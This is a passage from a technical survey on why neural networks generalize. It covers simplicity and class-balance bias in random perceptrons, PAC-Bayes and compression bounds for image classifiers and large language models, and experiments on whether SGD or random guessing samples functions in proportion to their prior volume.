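- Weights 1 and 2 give an output of 1 on the inputs 10, 01 and 11, so T = 3.
- Weights −1 and 2 give an output of 1 on 01 and 11, so T = 2.
- Weights 1 and −2 give an output of 1 on 10 only, so T = 1.
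- Weights −1 and −2 never give an output of 1, so T = 0.

In general, let J be the sum of the positive weights. For any input, call the bits that equal 1 the active set, and form a new set from the positive weights outside the active set and the negative weights inside it. The sizes of the weights in this new set add up to J minus the perceptron's weighted sum, so the output is 1 exactly when this total is less than J. Different inputs give different new sets, so T equals the number of sets of weights whose sizes add up to less than J, which is the position of J in the ordered list of all 2^n such totals. With probability 1, the totals are all different, so each sign pattern has its own J and therefore its own T.

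For seven inputs, the contrast with a function chosen uniformly from all 2^128 is large:

| Number of inputs with output 1 | Perceptron without bias term | Uniformly random function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | about 3 × 10^−37 % |
| exactly 64 | 0.8% | 7% |
| between 47 and 81 | 27% | 99.8% |

The constant function is the only one with T = 0, so its probability is 1/128. The perceptron can compute just seven functions with T = 1, so their average probability is 1/896. At T = 64, the total probability is also 1/128, but it is divided among a very large number of functions. Individual functions with unbalanced outputs are therefore much more probable on average than balanced ones.

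Unbalanced functions are simple in at least one sense. If a function outputs 1 on only t inputs, one can define it by listing those inputs, which takes at most 7t − 1 uses of "and" and "or". Mingard and colleagues used this fact to connect the theorem to simplicity. Simple functions can still be balanced, as is the function that copies one input bit.

The theorem also depends on the input encoding. If −1 replaces 0, every input has an opposite with all signs reversed, and a perceptron without a bias term gives opposite outputs for the two inputs. T is then always half the number of inputs, so the preference for unbalanced functions disappears. Mingard and colleagues regard this as an exception due to a special symmetry. Adding hidden layers or a sufficiently large bias term restores the preference.

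### The effect of ReLU layers

Adding linear hidden layers does not change the distribution of T, but adding ReLU layers shifts it towards the extremes. Mingard and colleagues proved this kind of effect for infinitely wide layers. Without bias terms, each additional ReLU layer lowers the average entropy of the function for any set of inputs, unless they are all already perfectly correlated. With bias terms, the result holds if their variance is large enough, and otherwise only after a sufficient number of layers.

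The reason is that a ReLU layer makes the network's internal representations of different inputs more alike. If two inputs have correlation ρ before the layer, meaning the cosine of the angle between them, their correlation afterwards is

(1/π) [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ],

which is greater than ρ whenever ρ is between 0 and 1. The probability that the network gives the two inputs the same output is 1 − (arccos ρ)/π. Take the inputs 1000000 and 0100000, which have no ones in common and hence a correlation of 0. A perceptron gives them the same output half of the time. One hidden layer raises their correlation to 0.32 and the probability of agreement to 60 percent. With two layers the probability is 66 percent, and with three it is 71 percent.

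As the number of layers grows, all correlations approach 1 and the two constant functions take up almost all the probability. A stronger bias of this kind is therefore not always better, because it leaves little variety in the functions a network computes at initialization. In experiments with seven inputs and up to eight hidden layers of 64 units, the distribution of T rose at both ends but stayed fairly flat in the middle. Mingard and colleagues also found a bias towards unbalanced labellings in a four-layer convolutional network on samples of 100 images from MNIST and CIFAR10.

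Valle Pérez and colleagues had seen a related effect of depth on Lempel-Ziv complexity. Complex functions were more common with two hidden layers than with a perceptron, most likely because a perceptron cannot compute most of them. As depth increased from two hidden layers to eight, the functions became simpler again.

### How much does class balance explain?

Mingard and colleagues suggested that class balance might largely determine the rank plot, because perceptrons with Gaussian weights and those with uniform weights had nearly the same one. A simple calculation supports this. It uses a procedure that picks T uniformly from 0 to 128, then picks uniformly among all functions with T ones, so any bias toward simple functions comes only from class balance. The two constant functions each get a probability of 1/129, each function with a single 1 gets about 6 × 10^−5, and each function with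 64 ones gets about 3 × 10^−40.

Each value of T, the number of ones in a function's output string, has the same total probability. If functions with the same T were also equally likely, a function's probability would be inversely proportional to the number of functions that share its T. The rank plot would then be a staircase that follows Zipf's law on average and spans 37 orders of magnitude. Lempel-Ziv scores would also fall as probability rose, because strings with very few ones split into few phrases. Zipf's law and the correlation with complexity are therefore not enough to show that simple functions are more likely than complex ones with the same class balance.

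Separate evidence for such a preference comes from the perceptron functions with T = 64, where the seven most probable were the ones that copy a single input bit. For five inputs and uniformly distributed weights, Mingard and colleagues calculated the exact probability of copying the last bit. This requires that bit's weight to be positive, the other weights to be negative, and the positive weight to be larger than the others' combined magnitude. The probability is 1/(2^5 × 5!) = 1/3,840, about three times the average for functions with the same T. With Gaussian weights, it was about ten times the average.

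Mingard and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. The weight vectors that produce a given perceptron function form a cone defined by linear inequalities. Complex functions tend to need more complicated inequalities, and they conjectured that this makes the cones for those functions smaller.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar pattern after training. They trained a smaller network on targets that all had perfectly balanced outputs. Its errors still varied considerably from target to target, so class balance alone cannot account for the difference. The errors increased with both the Lempel-Ziv score and the generalization complexity. But the two measures again rose together, so the experiment could not distinguish a bias toward short programs from a bias toward smoothness. Trained networks also did well on some targets that came from randomly drawn networks and had the maximum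 Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues inferred that the bias must involve a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv complexity. That notion could be algorithmic simplicity, but smoothness would also fit the observation.

Separating the effect of Lempel-Ziv complexity from that of sensitivity requires functions that are simple by one measure but not the other, and a random sample contains few of them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues reported one case. With five inputs, the string made of 1001 repeated eight times describes a function that outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal, which is the negation of their parity. This function never appeared in 10^8 draws, although its string splits into four Lempel-Ziv phrases, as many as the string for copying the fourth bit. Its sensitivity is 2, close to the 2.5 of a random five-bit function.

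This suggests that a low Lempel-Ziv score is not enough to make a function common, as one would expect if networks favour smooth functions. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample is small relative to the number of functions. The 2^32 functions of five bits have an average probability of 2.3 × 10^−10, and even a function 20 times more probable than that would more likely than not be missing from a sample of 10^8.

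## From prior probability to error bounds: PAC-Bayes, 1998 to 2026

The counting experiments show that random networks produce some functions far more often than others. A PAC-Bayes theorem turns such a bias into an upper bound on the error on new data. This bound decreases as the marginal likelihood P(S) increases, where P(S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network correctly labels every example in the training set S.

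### The theorem for zero training error

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", because the guarantee allows for some error and for a small chance of a misleading training set. "Bayes" refers to the prior over functions. David McAllester published the first theorems of this kind in 1998, and John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened them in 2001. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied the tighter version to networks that fit their training data perfectly, for which it becomes

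−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Here m is the number of training examples, which must be independent draws from the same source as the new inputs. The number δ is the accepted chance that an unlucky training set makes the guarantee fail. P(S) is the sum of P(f) over all functions f that fit the training set S, and ε is the average error on new inputs of functions drawn from the prior and kept only if they fit all of S. Applying the bound to trained networks therefore requires assuming that SGD finds functions with roughly the same probabilities as this procedure.

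The proof relies on the fact that a function with a high error rate is unlikely to fit a large training set. A function with an error rate of 20 percent labels a random example correctly with probability 0.8, so it fits 10,000 examples with probability 0.8^10,000, or about e^−2231. Averaged over training sets, the combined prior probability of functions that are at least this bad and still fit the data is therefore at most e^−2231. In at least 95 percent of training sets, it is at most 20 times that average, or e^−2228. If P(S), the combined prior probability of all functions that fit, is e^−2000, bad functions make up a negligible fraction of it. If P(S) is only e^−2300, the bound doesn't limit that fraction. This version fixes the 20 percent threshold in advance. Covering all thresholds adds a term of about ln m, where m is the number of training examples.

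For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2m/δ) is about 12.9. If ln(1/P(S)) is 2,000, the right-hand side is 2,012.9/9,999 = 0.2013, so the error is at most 1 − e^−0.2013, or about 18 percent.

An unbiased prior gives each of the 2^10,000 possible labellings the same probability, so ln 1/P(S) is 6,931 and the bound is about 50 percent, the error rate of random guessing between two classes. A biased prior does not help with random labels either. The probabilities of all labellings add up to 1, so at most one labelling in 1,000 can be more than 1,000 times as probable as the average, and even a factor of 1,000 lowers the bound by less than 0.04 percentage points.

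In the first case P(S) is about 10^−869, but the bound can still be useful because it depends on the logarithm of P(S), divided by the number of examples. A low bound means that the prior compresses the labels well. Here, a code based on the prior could store the 10,000 labels in about 2,885 bits, or 0.29 bits per label, whereas the unbiased prior needs one bit per label.

### Estimating P(S) with Gaussian processes

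A probability of 10^−869 is too small to measure by sampling random networks and counting, so the estimates again rely on the Gaussian process approximation, which treats the outputs of a very wide random network as jointly Gaussian. A formula gives the covariances of these outputs for fully connected ReLU networks. For more complicated architectures, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) estimated them from a sample of randomly initialized networks.

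P(S) depends on these covariances, and is large when images with strongly correlated outputs tend to share a label. For two images whose outputs have a correlation of 0.9, the prior assigns a probability of 43 percent to both having the label 1, and 7 percent to the first having the label 1 and the second the label 0. An unbiased prior would assign 25 percent to each combination.

No exact formula for P(S) exists for thousands of images, so both papers used a standard approximation called expectation propagation. On 1,000 inputs, its estimate of ln P(S) differed by less than about 10 percent from that of a cruder method. If ln 1/P(S) were 2,200 instead of 2,000 in the example above, the bound would rise from about 18 to 20 percent, so errors of this size matter little for a rough guarantee. But neither approximation has been proven accurate, so the computed bounds are less rigorous than the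 theorem. The computing time grows with the cube of m, which limits the method to around 100,000 examples.

### Bounds for image classifiers

In 2018 Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated bounds for a convolutional network with four hidden layers and a fully connected network with one. They used 10,000 training images from each of three datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. To get a two-class problem, they merged the first five classes into one and the last five into another.

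| Dataset | Convolutional: error | Convolutional: bound | Fully connected: error | Fully connected: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The MNIST bounds are five to six times the measured errors but far below the error rate of random guessing. Both the bounds and the errors rose when Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, whereas bounds based only on the size of the function class do not change with the labels.

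The CIFAR10 bounds guarantee almost nothing. One is barely better than guessing. The other implies, by the formula, an estimated P(S) below 2^−10,000, so the prior gave the true labels less probability than an unbiased prior would have. The network still classified about two thirds of new images correctly.

To see how this can happen, suppose the learner receives the examples one at a time. P(S) is then the product of the probabilities of getting each label right after seeing the previous ones, so that

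ln 1/P(S) = Σ −ln(1 − p_i),

where p_i is the probability of getting example i wrong. A coin flip adds 0.69 to the sum, while a mistake made with 99 percent confidence adds 4.6. A moderate number of confident mistakes can therefore make P(S) very small even if most predictions are correct. The sum also includes the errors from early on, when the learner had seen little data.

Valle-Pérez and Louis used this decomposition to show how loose the bound is for large training sets. If the error falls in proportion to m^−α, with α between 0 and 1, as it often does in practice, the bound falls with the same exponent. If the error probabilities also do not vary too much, the bound ends up 1/(1 − α) times the error, which is twice the error for α = 0.5. No valid upper bound can be lower on average than the error, so for large m this one cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

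They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, again with two classes. The error and the bound fell at similar rates as the training set grew, and these rates depended mainly on the dataset. At 15,000 training images, architectures with lower bounds tended to have lower errors. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images of Japanese characters, the bound also correctly ranked three ways of pooling (combining the outputs of neighbouring units). But the Gaussian process approximation assumes infinite width, so it cannot explain differences between narrow and wide networks, and the bound does not depend on the training algorithm.

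Unlike the earlier version, which bounds only the average error of the functions that fit, the 2020 version also applies to individual functions. It holds for all but a fraction γ of these functions, weighted by their prior probability, and adds ln(1/γ) to the numerator. With γ = 0.001 and m = 10,000, this raises the error bound by less than 0.07 percentage points. The bound can therefore apply even if training does not reproduce the prior's proportions exactly, as long as training does not favour the functions in the excluded fraction.

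Most other PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use a prior over parameters and consider only the neighbourhood of one trained solution. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that moving from parameters to functions never makes the relevant term of the bound larger. It can make the term considerably smaller. For example, a layer of 40 hidden units has about 8 × 10^47 reorderings that leave the function unchanged, and a calculation that counts only one of them can overestimate ln 1/P(S) by as much as 110.

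### Bounds from compressed networks

A second approach avoids P(S) by using the prior probability of the single function h that training found. For error rates between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / (2m)].

The prior here is Solomonoff's, which favours functions with short programs. If a file of C bits encodes h, then ln 1/P(h) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. A classifier that fits 10,000 examples and compresses to 1,000 bits is guaranteed to have an error of at most 19 percent.

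In 2019, Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain bounds for networks trained on large image datasets, though Valle-Pérez and Louis considered these bounds still very loose. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues made networks compressible by letting training change the weights only along a limited number of randomly chosen directions. A random seed reproduces the starting weights and the directions, so the compressed file needs to contain little more than the distance moved along each direction.

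Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended the method to models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the actual token using the model's predicted probabilities. Uniform guessing gives a loss of log2 V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens, so a bound above this value is "vacuous" because it doesn't guarantee that the model does better than guessing. The loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues therefore capped it by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

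| Model | What the file contains | Bound, bits per token | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, restricted training (2023) | changes from the random starting weights | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary training (2024) | all weights, rounded | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B (2024) | all weights, rounded to 2 bits | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B (2024) | all weights, rounded to 2 bits | 6.39 | 14.97 |

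The model covered by the 2023 guarantee performed poorly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture with ordinary training, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinarily trained model was 70.76 bits per token, far worse than random guessing.

The 2023 bound treats whole documents as the independent examples. Much of the improvement in the next year came from counting individual tokens instead. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) proved a bound that allows this even though tokens depend on one another. One of their datasets had 1.2 trillion tokens, so even a compressed model of many billions of bits was small by comparison. They could therefore use publicly available models and compress all the weights after training.

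The new guarantee is narrower. It covers the average loss when the contexts are those in the dataset and only the next token is drawn afresh, so it does not directly apply to new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that it still requires generalization, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. They also tested models based on simple word statistics. The best of these, which predicts each token from the previous one alone, had a bound of 10.5 bits, compared with 7.6 for GPT-2.

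LLaMA2-70B has a worse bound than LLaMA2-7B because its file is about ten times as large, which makes the square-root term about three times as large. Larger models usually predict better, so the worse bound reflects the compression method more than the models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) obtains bounds that improve with model size when the training data grow in proportion to the number of parameters. It does so by taking into account that larger models have less variable loss and lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded.

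### The bounds of 2026

A file of rounded weights grows with the number of parameters, even if the model has learned very little. One can instead describe how to train the model. In prequential coding, a sender transmits the training data in batches, encoding each batch using the model trained on the previous ones. The receiver repeats the training and ends up with the same model. For a Bayesian learner, this code's length is the sum for ln 1/P(S) given above, in bits. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the code's regret, roughly the extra length due to learning along the way, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters.

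The full code is long because it must reproduce every unpredictable detail of the text. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this length by training a "student" model on text that the student generates itself. At each step, the student produces numbered candidates from a known random seed. A "teacher" model, usually trained on real text, determines which candidate the student trains on next, and the file records only that candidate's number. If the two models agree, almost any candidate will do, and the number takes only a few bits. In general, it takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two models' distributions, the same formula that Hinton and van Camp used for the number of bits needed to encode a weight.

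For language models with a compute-optimal balance of size and data, the resulting file has about one bit per parameter. The bounds for billion-parameter models are the best so far, and are lower than those from 4-bit rounding even if we assume that rounding doesn't reduce accuracy. The bounds also tighten as models grow. Among models with the same loss, larger ones had much shorter files. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, because the file describes the student.

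Other bounds from 2026 come from compressing something smaller than a whole language model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, after further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. They trained a teacher without tight limits on its size, then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent above the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured accuracy.

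The file contains only the student's changes to Qwen3.5-4B. The original model is part of the prior and adds nothing to the description length, so the result shows only that the additional training was simple. The theorem also requires a prior that does not depend on the training examples, which is hard to verify if the original model may have been trained on some of them.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of active features in a learned dictionary. Its bounds are much closer to the loss from guessing, at 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, where guessing gives a loss of 17.97. For models that judge text, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) returns to the older approach of measuring the size of the rounded parameters after lossless compression.

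### Why a good bound does not identify the prior

The theorem holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data. Suppose we assign a random label to every possible input and choose a prior that gives the resulting function a probability of one half. The function has no short program and is not smooth, yet if 10,000 training examples agree with it, the bound on the error is 0.14 percent. Low bounds on MNIST therefore show that the network's prior suits those labels, not that it favours short programs. The Gaussian process calculation suggests a simpler reason for the match, which is that similar images usually have the same label, so a prior that favours smooth functions would also suit the labels.

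Compression bounds involve short descriptions, but researchers choose the prior, and the calculation does not use the probability P(f) that a random network computes f. A low bound shows that the compressed model's description is short relative to the amount of data. For LLaMA2-7B, that description is still about 14 billion bits long before the final compression. Sterkenburg and colleagues dispute the broader claim that the simplicity of individual functions explains generalization.

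For parity, a prior that favours short programs and one that favours smooth functions would give very different bounds. Suppose 10,000 random examples are labelled by the parity of 20 bits. If the first prior assigns this function a probability of 2^−100 because it has a short program, it guarantees an error below 1 percent. The prior that favours smooth functions would assign these labels about as little probability as random ones, so its bound would be close to 50 percent.

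## Does training sample from the prior? 2020 to 2026

P(f) is the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. It can explain generalization in trained networks only if training tends to produce the same functions. One hypothesis is that SGD finds each function that fits the training data about as often as that function appears among random networks that fit the data. Experiments with wide networks and 10,000 images support this, but with a few dozen images SGD does much better than random sampling.

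### Why SGD might behave like random sampling

Among random networks that fit the training set S, a given interpolator f turns up with probability

P_B(f|S) = P(f)/P(S),

which is the Bayesian posterior probability of f. Since P(S) is the same for every f, an interpolator that is a thousand times as probable as another in the prior is still a thousand times as probable in the posterior. Let P_SGD(f|S) be the probability that SGD, starting from random parameters, arrives at f. The claim is that the two probabilities are roughly equal.

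It is not obvious that training samples from the prior, because SGD moves downhill from its starting point and does not draw from a distribution. One argument that it does relies on noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD closely resembles Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and has the right size, Langevin dynamics eventually visits parameter settings in proportion to their posterior probability. But the noise in SGD comes from the random choice of batches and is stronger in some directions than in others. Training also usually stops long before the process could settle into a stable distribution.

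*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, adds an argument that does not require training to reach a steady state. If the parameter settings for one function fill a region many orders of magnitude larger than those for another, more starting points probably lead to the first function. The paper compares this with the evolution of RNA, which tends to reach the structures that random sequences most often fold into. The argument requires very large differences in volume, because the details of training could easily outweigh small ones.

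### Comparing trained and sampled networks

Mingard and colleagues tested the claim by estimating both probabilities. They identified each function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 images in two classes. That leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) different functions that fit the training data. To estimate P_SGD, they typically trained a network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starts. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and counted how often each labelling appeared.

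Estimating P_B required the Gaussian process approximation, because random networks almost never fit 10,000 images. When the training loss is the squared difference between output and label, the approximation gives an exact formula for the posterior, so Mingard and colleagues sampled labellings directly from the posterior. For cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, they also needed expectation propagation.

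In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. A million training runs and a million posterior samples had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for nearly all the runs and nearly all the samples. A few tens of labellings made up 90 percent of the probability under either method. For these frequent labellings, the two probabilities were typically within a factor of ten of each other.

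The table compares this experiment with three others that used squared-error loss. "Shared" labellings are those that both methods found.

| Task | Error, sampling | Error, training | Shared labellings among samples | Shared labellings among training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10,000 images | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| Film reviews, 45,000 texts | 5.04% | 5.22% | 54.1% | 77.0% |
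| Radar signals, 301 examples | 5.41% | 4.59% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| MNIST, 20% of labels random | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

The overlap for film reviews is hard to interpret because there were only 2,200 training runs. The result with random labels is clearer. Training still found almost all the labellings that were probable under sampling, but three quarters of its runs ended in labellings that sampling never produced, and its error was more than twice as high. The match was also weaker with only 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images, and in one such experiment the labellings found by sampling accounted for about 40 percent of training runs. Mingard and colleagues expected this pattern, because the posterior is less concentrated on a few functions when data are fewer or noisier.

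The close match on 10,000 images is less surprising than 913 shared labellings might suggest. A few hard images caused most of the errors, and errors on different images were almost independent, so the probability of a labelling was close to the product of the probabilities of its individual labels. If training and sampling give similar error rates on the few hard images, they will also give similar probabilities for many labellings. The plots also include only labellings that appeared at least ten times in a sample, so with a million draws they cover probabilities above 10^−5. For the vast majority of interpolators, whose average probability is about 10^−30, the agreement remains a conjecture.

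The Gaussian process approximation adds further uncertainty. It describes infinitely wide networks, whereas the trained networks were finite. With squared-error loss, it also samples functions whose outputs on the training images are close to the target values of 1 and −1, which is a stricter condition than giving the right labels. The cross-entropy calculations avoid this condition, but they use expectation propagation, which underestimates the probabilities. Mingard and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying all the probabilities in an experiment by a constant, which was 3.59 for MNIST but about 115,000 for the film reviews. The correction leaves relative probabilities unchanged, so it can't create a correlation, but it means the absolute values are not independent evidence of agreement.

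The average error also varied with the training method. With the same network, data and batch size, and therefore the same posterior, it ranged from 1.02 percent for RMSprop to 2.63 percent for Adagrad, both variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each parameter. Mingard and colleagues regard such differences as second-order effects. In their view, the prior explains why the error is far below the 50 percent of random guessing, and the training method accounts for the remaining variation. That variation can still matter in practice, since Adagrad made more than twice as many errors as RMSprop.

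### Guessing until the network fits

A more direct test would sample finite networks without the Gaussian process approximation. There was already some evidence that good generalization did not depend mainly on the choice of training method. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that an image network generalized far better than a linear model when trained with each of 13 methods, 11 of them gradient-based. But each method still searches for a solution step by step, so any of them could add its own bias.

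In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2022) replaced optimization with "guess and check", which redraws all the weights at random until the network labels every training example correctly. They proposed that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well fill most of the volume. This claim is now known as the volume hypothesis. If it is true, guessing should also produce networks that generalize.

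Guessing takes 1/P(S) attempts on average. If the prior favored no labeling over another, 32 examples in two classes would take 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, attempts. Chiang and colleagues therefore used between 2 and 32 training images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. Their network, a small convolutional network called LeNet with more than 10,000 parameters, could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks nevertheless did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained with SGD.

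However, this comparison grouped the networks by their training loss after rescaling the weights. Rescaling is needed because multiplying the weights of a ReLU network by a large number lowers the loss of a correct classifier without changing its labels. In their slides, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that without this grouping SGD would do "much much better", because most guessed networks have a higher loss. The guesses that match SGD in loss are therefore not the typical interpolators that the volume hypothesis is about.

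Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem with the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, which started SGD from unusually large weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network labels the training images correctly. SGD then almost stops changing the weights, which leaves the boundary between the classes close to the training images. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 LeNet networks for each method, trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD reached a test accuracy of 83.6 percent and guessing 82.8 percent. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Guessing did not improve, because the overall size of the weights in a layer does not affect the predicted labels.

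They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted all the training images. In almost every case, further training raised the test accuracy, and the final networks performed about as well as those trained from an ordinary start. SGD therefore moves beyond typical interpolators to parameter settings that generalize better and are rare among random ones.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks, including fully connected networks and a small ResNet. Wider networks did better with SGD but about the same with guessing, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks did worse with guessing, and either worse or no differently with SGD. They attribute this to the architecture, but limit the claim to training sets of at most 32 images because deep networks often do well with more data.

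These effects may not be general. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which the network is essentially a product of matrices. It proves that guessing generalizes worse as the matrices become wider, while gradient descent still generalizes well, so the volume hypothesis fails in this setting. It also proves that guessing improves with depth, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed in image networks.

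### A guarantee for guessing

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) and Berchenko (2024) explain why guessing can generalize at all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarizes their common argument. Suppose a single guess has probability p of computing the target function, which supplied the training labels. The target fits every training set, so guessing stops when it reaches the target, if not before. Reaching the target takes 1/p guesses on average, so the procedure tries at most about 1/p functions before it stops.

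As in the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound, a function with an error rate of at least ε rarely fits m independent examples. The probability is less than e^(−εm). If the procedure tries 1/p functions, the expected number of such bad functions that happen to fit is therefore at most about e^(−εm)/p. This is small once εm is somewhat larger than ln(1/p). The error of the first guess that fits is thus unlikely to be much more than

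ln(1/p) / m.

This resembles the PAC-Bayes bound, with the prior probability of the target in place of P(S). The guarantee is useful if the target is probable enough, and redundant parameters can make it probable enough in a large network. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU units, one output and no bias terms, and each of its 785,000 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. If ten hidden units are enough to compute the target, the network computes it whenever the 7,850 weights of those ten units are set correctly and the outgoing weights of the other 990 are zero. The remaining 776,160 weights can have any values.

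If all 16 values are equally likely, p is at least 16^−8,840, so ln(1/p) is at most about 24,500. By the formula, about 245,000 examples are enough for an error of around 10 percent. If the target required exact values for all 785,000 weights, the same guarantee would take about 22 million examples. Each unused unit requires fixing only one weight, which is why a very large network can still favour functions that a small one can compute.

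Pakman and colleagues conclude that the volume hypothesis is a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation, because whether an interpolator generalizes depends on the target as well as the network and training set. The guarantee is only an upper limit on the error of guessing, so SGD could still do better.

### Larger networks and more data

Testing the hypothesis on larger training sets requires estimating volumes without waiting for randomly guessed parameters to fit the data. Methods from statistical physics can do this by treating the parameters like the positions of atoms and the loss like energy. The logarithm of a region's volume is then called its entropy, which is unrelated to the entropy that measures class balance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied this approach to a small network that separates points on spirals.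 Among parameter settings with no training errors or a very low loss, those in the largest volumes had very high test accuracy, which increased with network depth.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four kinds of task. They estimated the volume for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the test performance with the largest volume was often at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD. According to the version published in 2026, the advantage is larger in narrow networks, and in one example it disappears when the network is wide enough.

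This contradicts Peleg and Hein, who found that typical interpolators generalize worse than trained networks. A later study by an overlapping group, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, found an even larger advantage for high-volume solutions in grokking, where a network starts to generalize only long after it has fitted the training data. It compares training to cooling a material too quickly, with gradient descent getting stuck in a solution that does not generalize. In such cases, training has a bias of its own that harms generalization.

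Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volume around individual trained networks. They asked how likely the initialization distribution is to produce parameters in the region around a trained network where its behaviour hardly changes. They defined this region by a limit of 0.01 nats on the average divergence between the predictions of the original and the altered network. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

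Scherlis and Belrose estimated the region's volume by moving away from the trained parameters in random directions and recording how far they could go before reaching the limit. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions contribute almost all the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them, so the plain estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by sampling more often from directions in which the network is less sensitive, which they found using information the training algorithm had already collected, and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

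For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, which is more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store each one. The figure is a poor estimate of P(f) because it omits distant parameter settings that compute the same function, such as those with reordered units. Scherlis and Belrose also say they do not know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

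Comparisons of volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute numbers. An image network with 3.4 million parameters, trained to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images, ended up with a smaller volume than an ordinarily trained one, which agrees with the volume hypothesis. However, this difference appeared only late in training, and for much of the time before that, the network that generalized badly had the larger volume. The experiment also does not measure how often SGD reaches each kind of region, which is needed to link the prior to training.

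Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training samples exactly from the posterior. In a simple valley, gradient descent reaches the bottom quickly along steep directions and slowly along shallow ones, so it does not spread over the valley as the posterior would. They think it more likely that training reaches each valley with probability proportional to its prior volume, even if it samples unevenly within the valley.

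### Binary networks with 30 to 600 training images

Pakman and colleagues suggested that the conflicting results came from different amounts of data, and tested training sets between the extremes. They used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of weight settings in it. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had 76,282 weights and a wider one had 151,862. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with equal numbers from each of the ten classes.

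Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q. Counting them directly would mean checking 2^75,958 settings. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk that learns to avoid common combinations of A and Q:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for all combinations, and propose flipping a few weights, usually between three and nine.
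2. If the flips change the accuracies from (A, Q) to (A′, Q′), accept them with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1.
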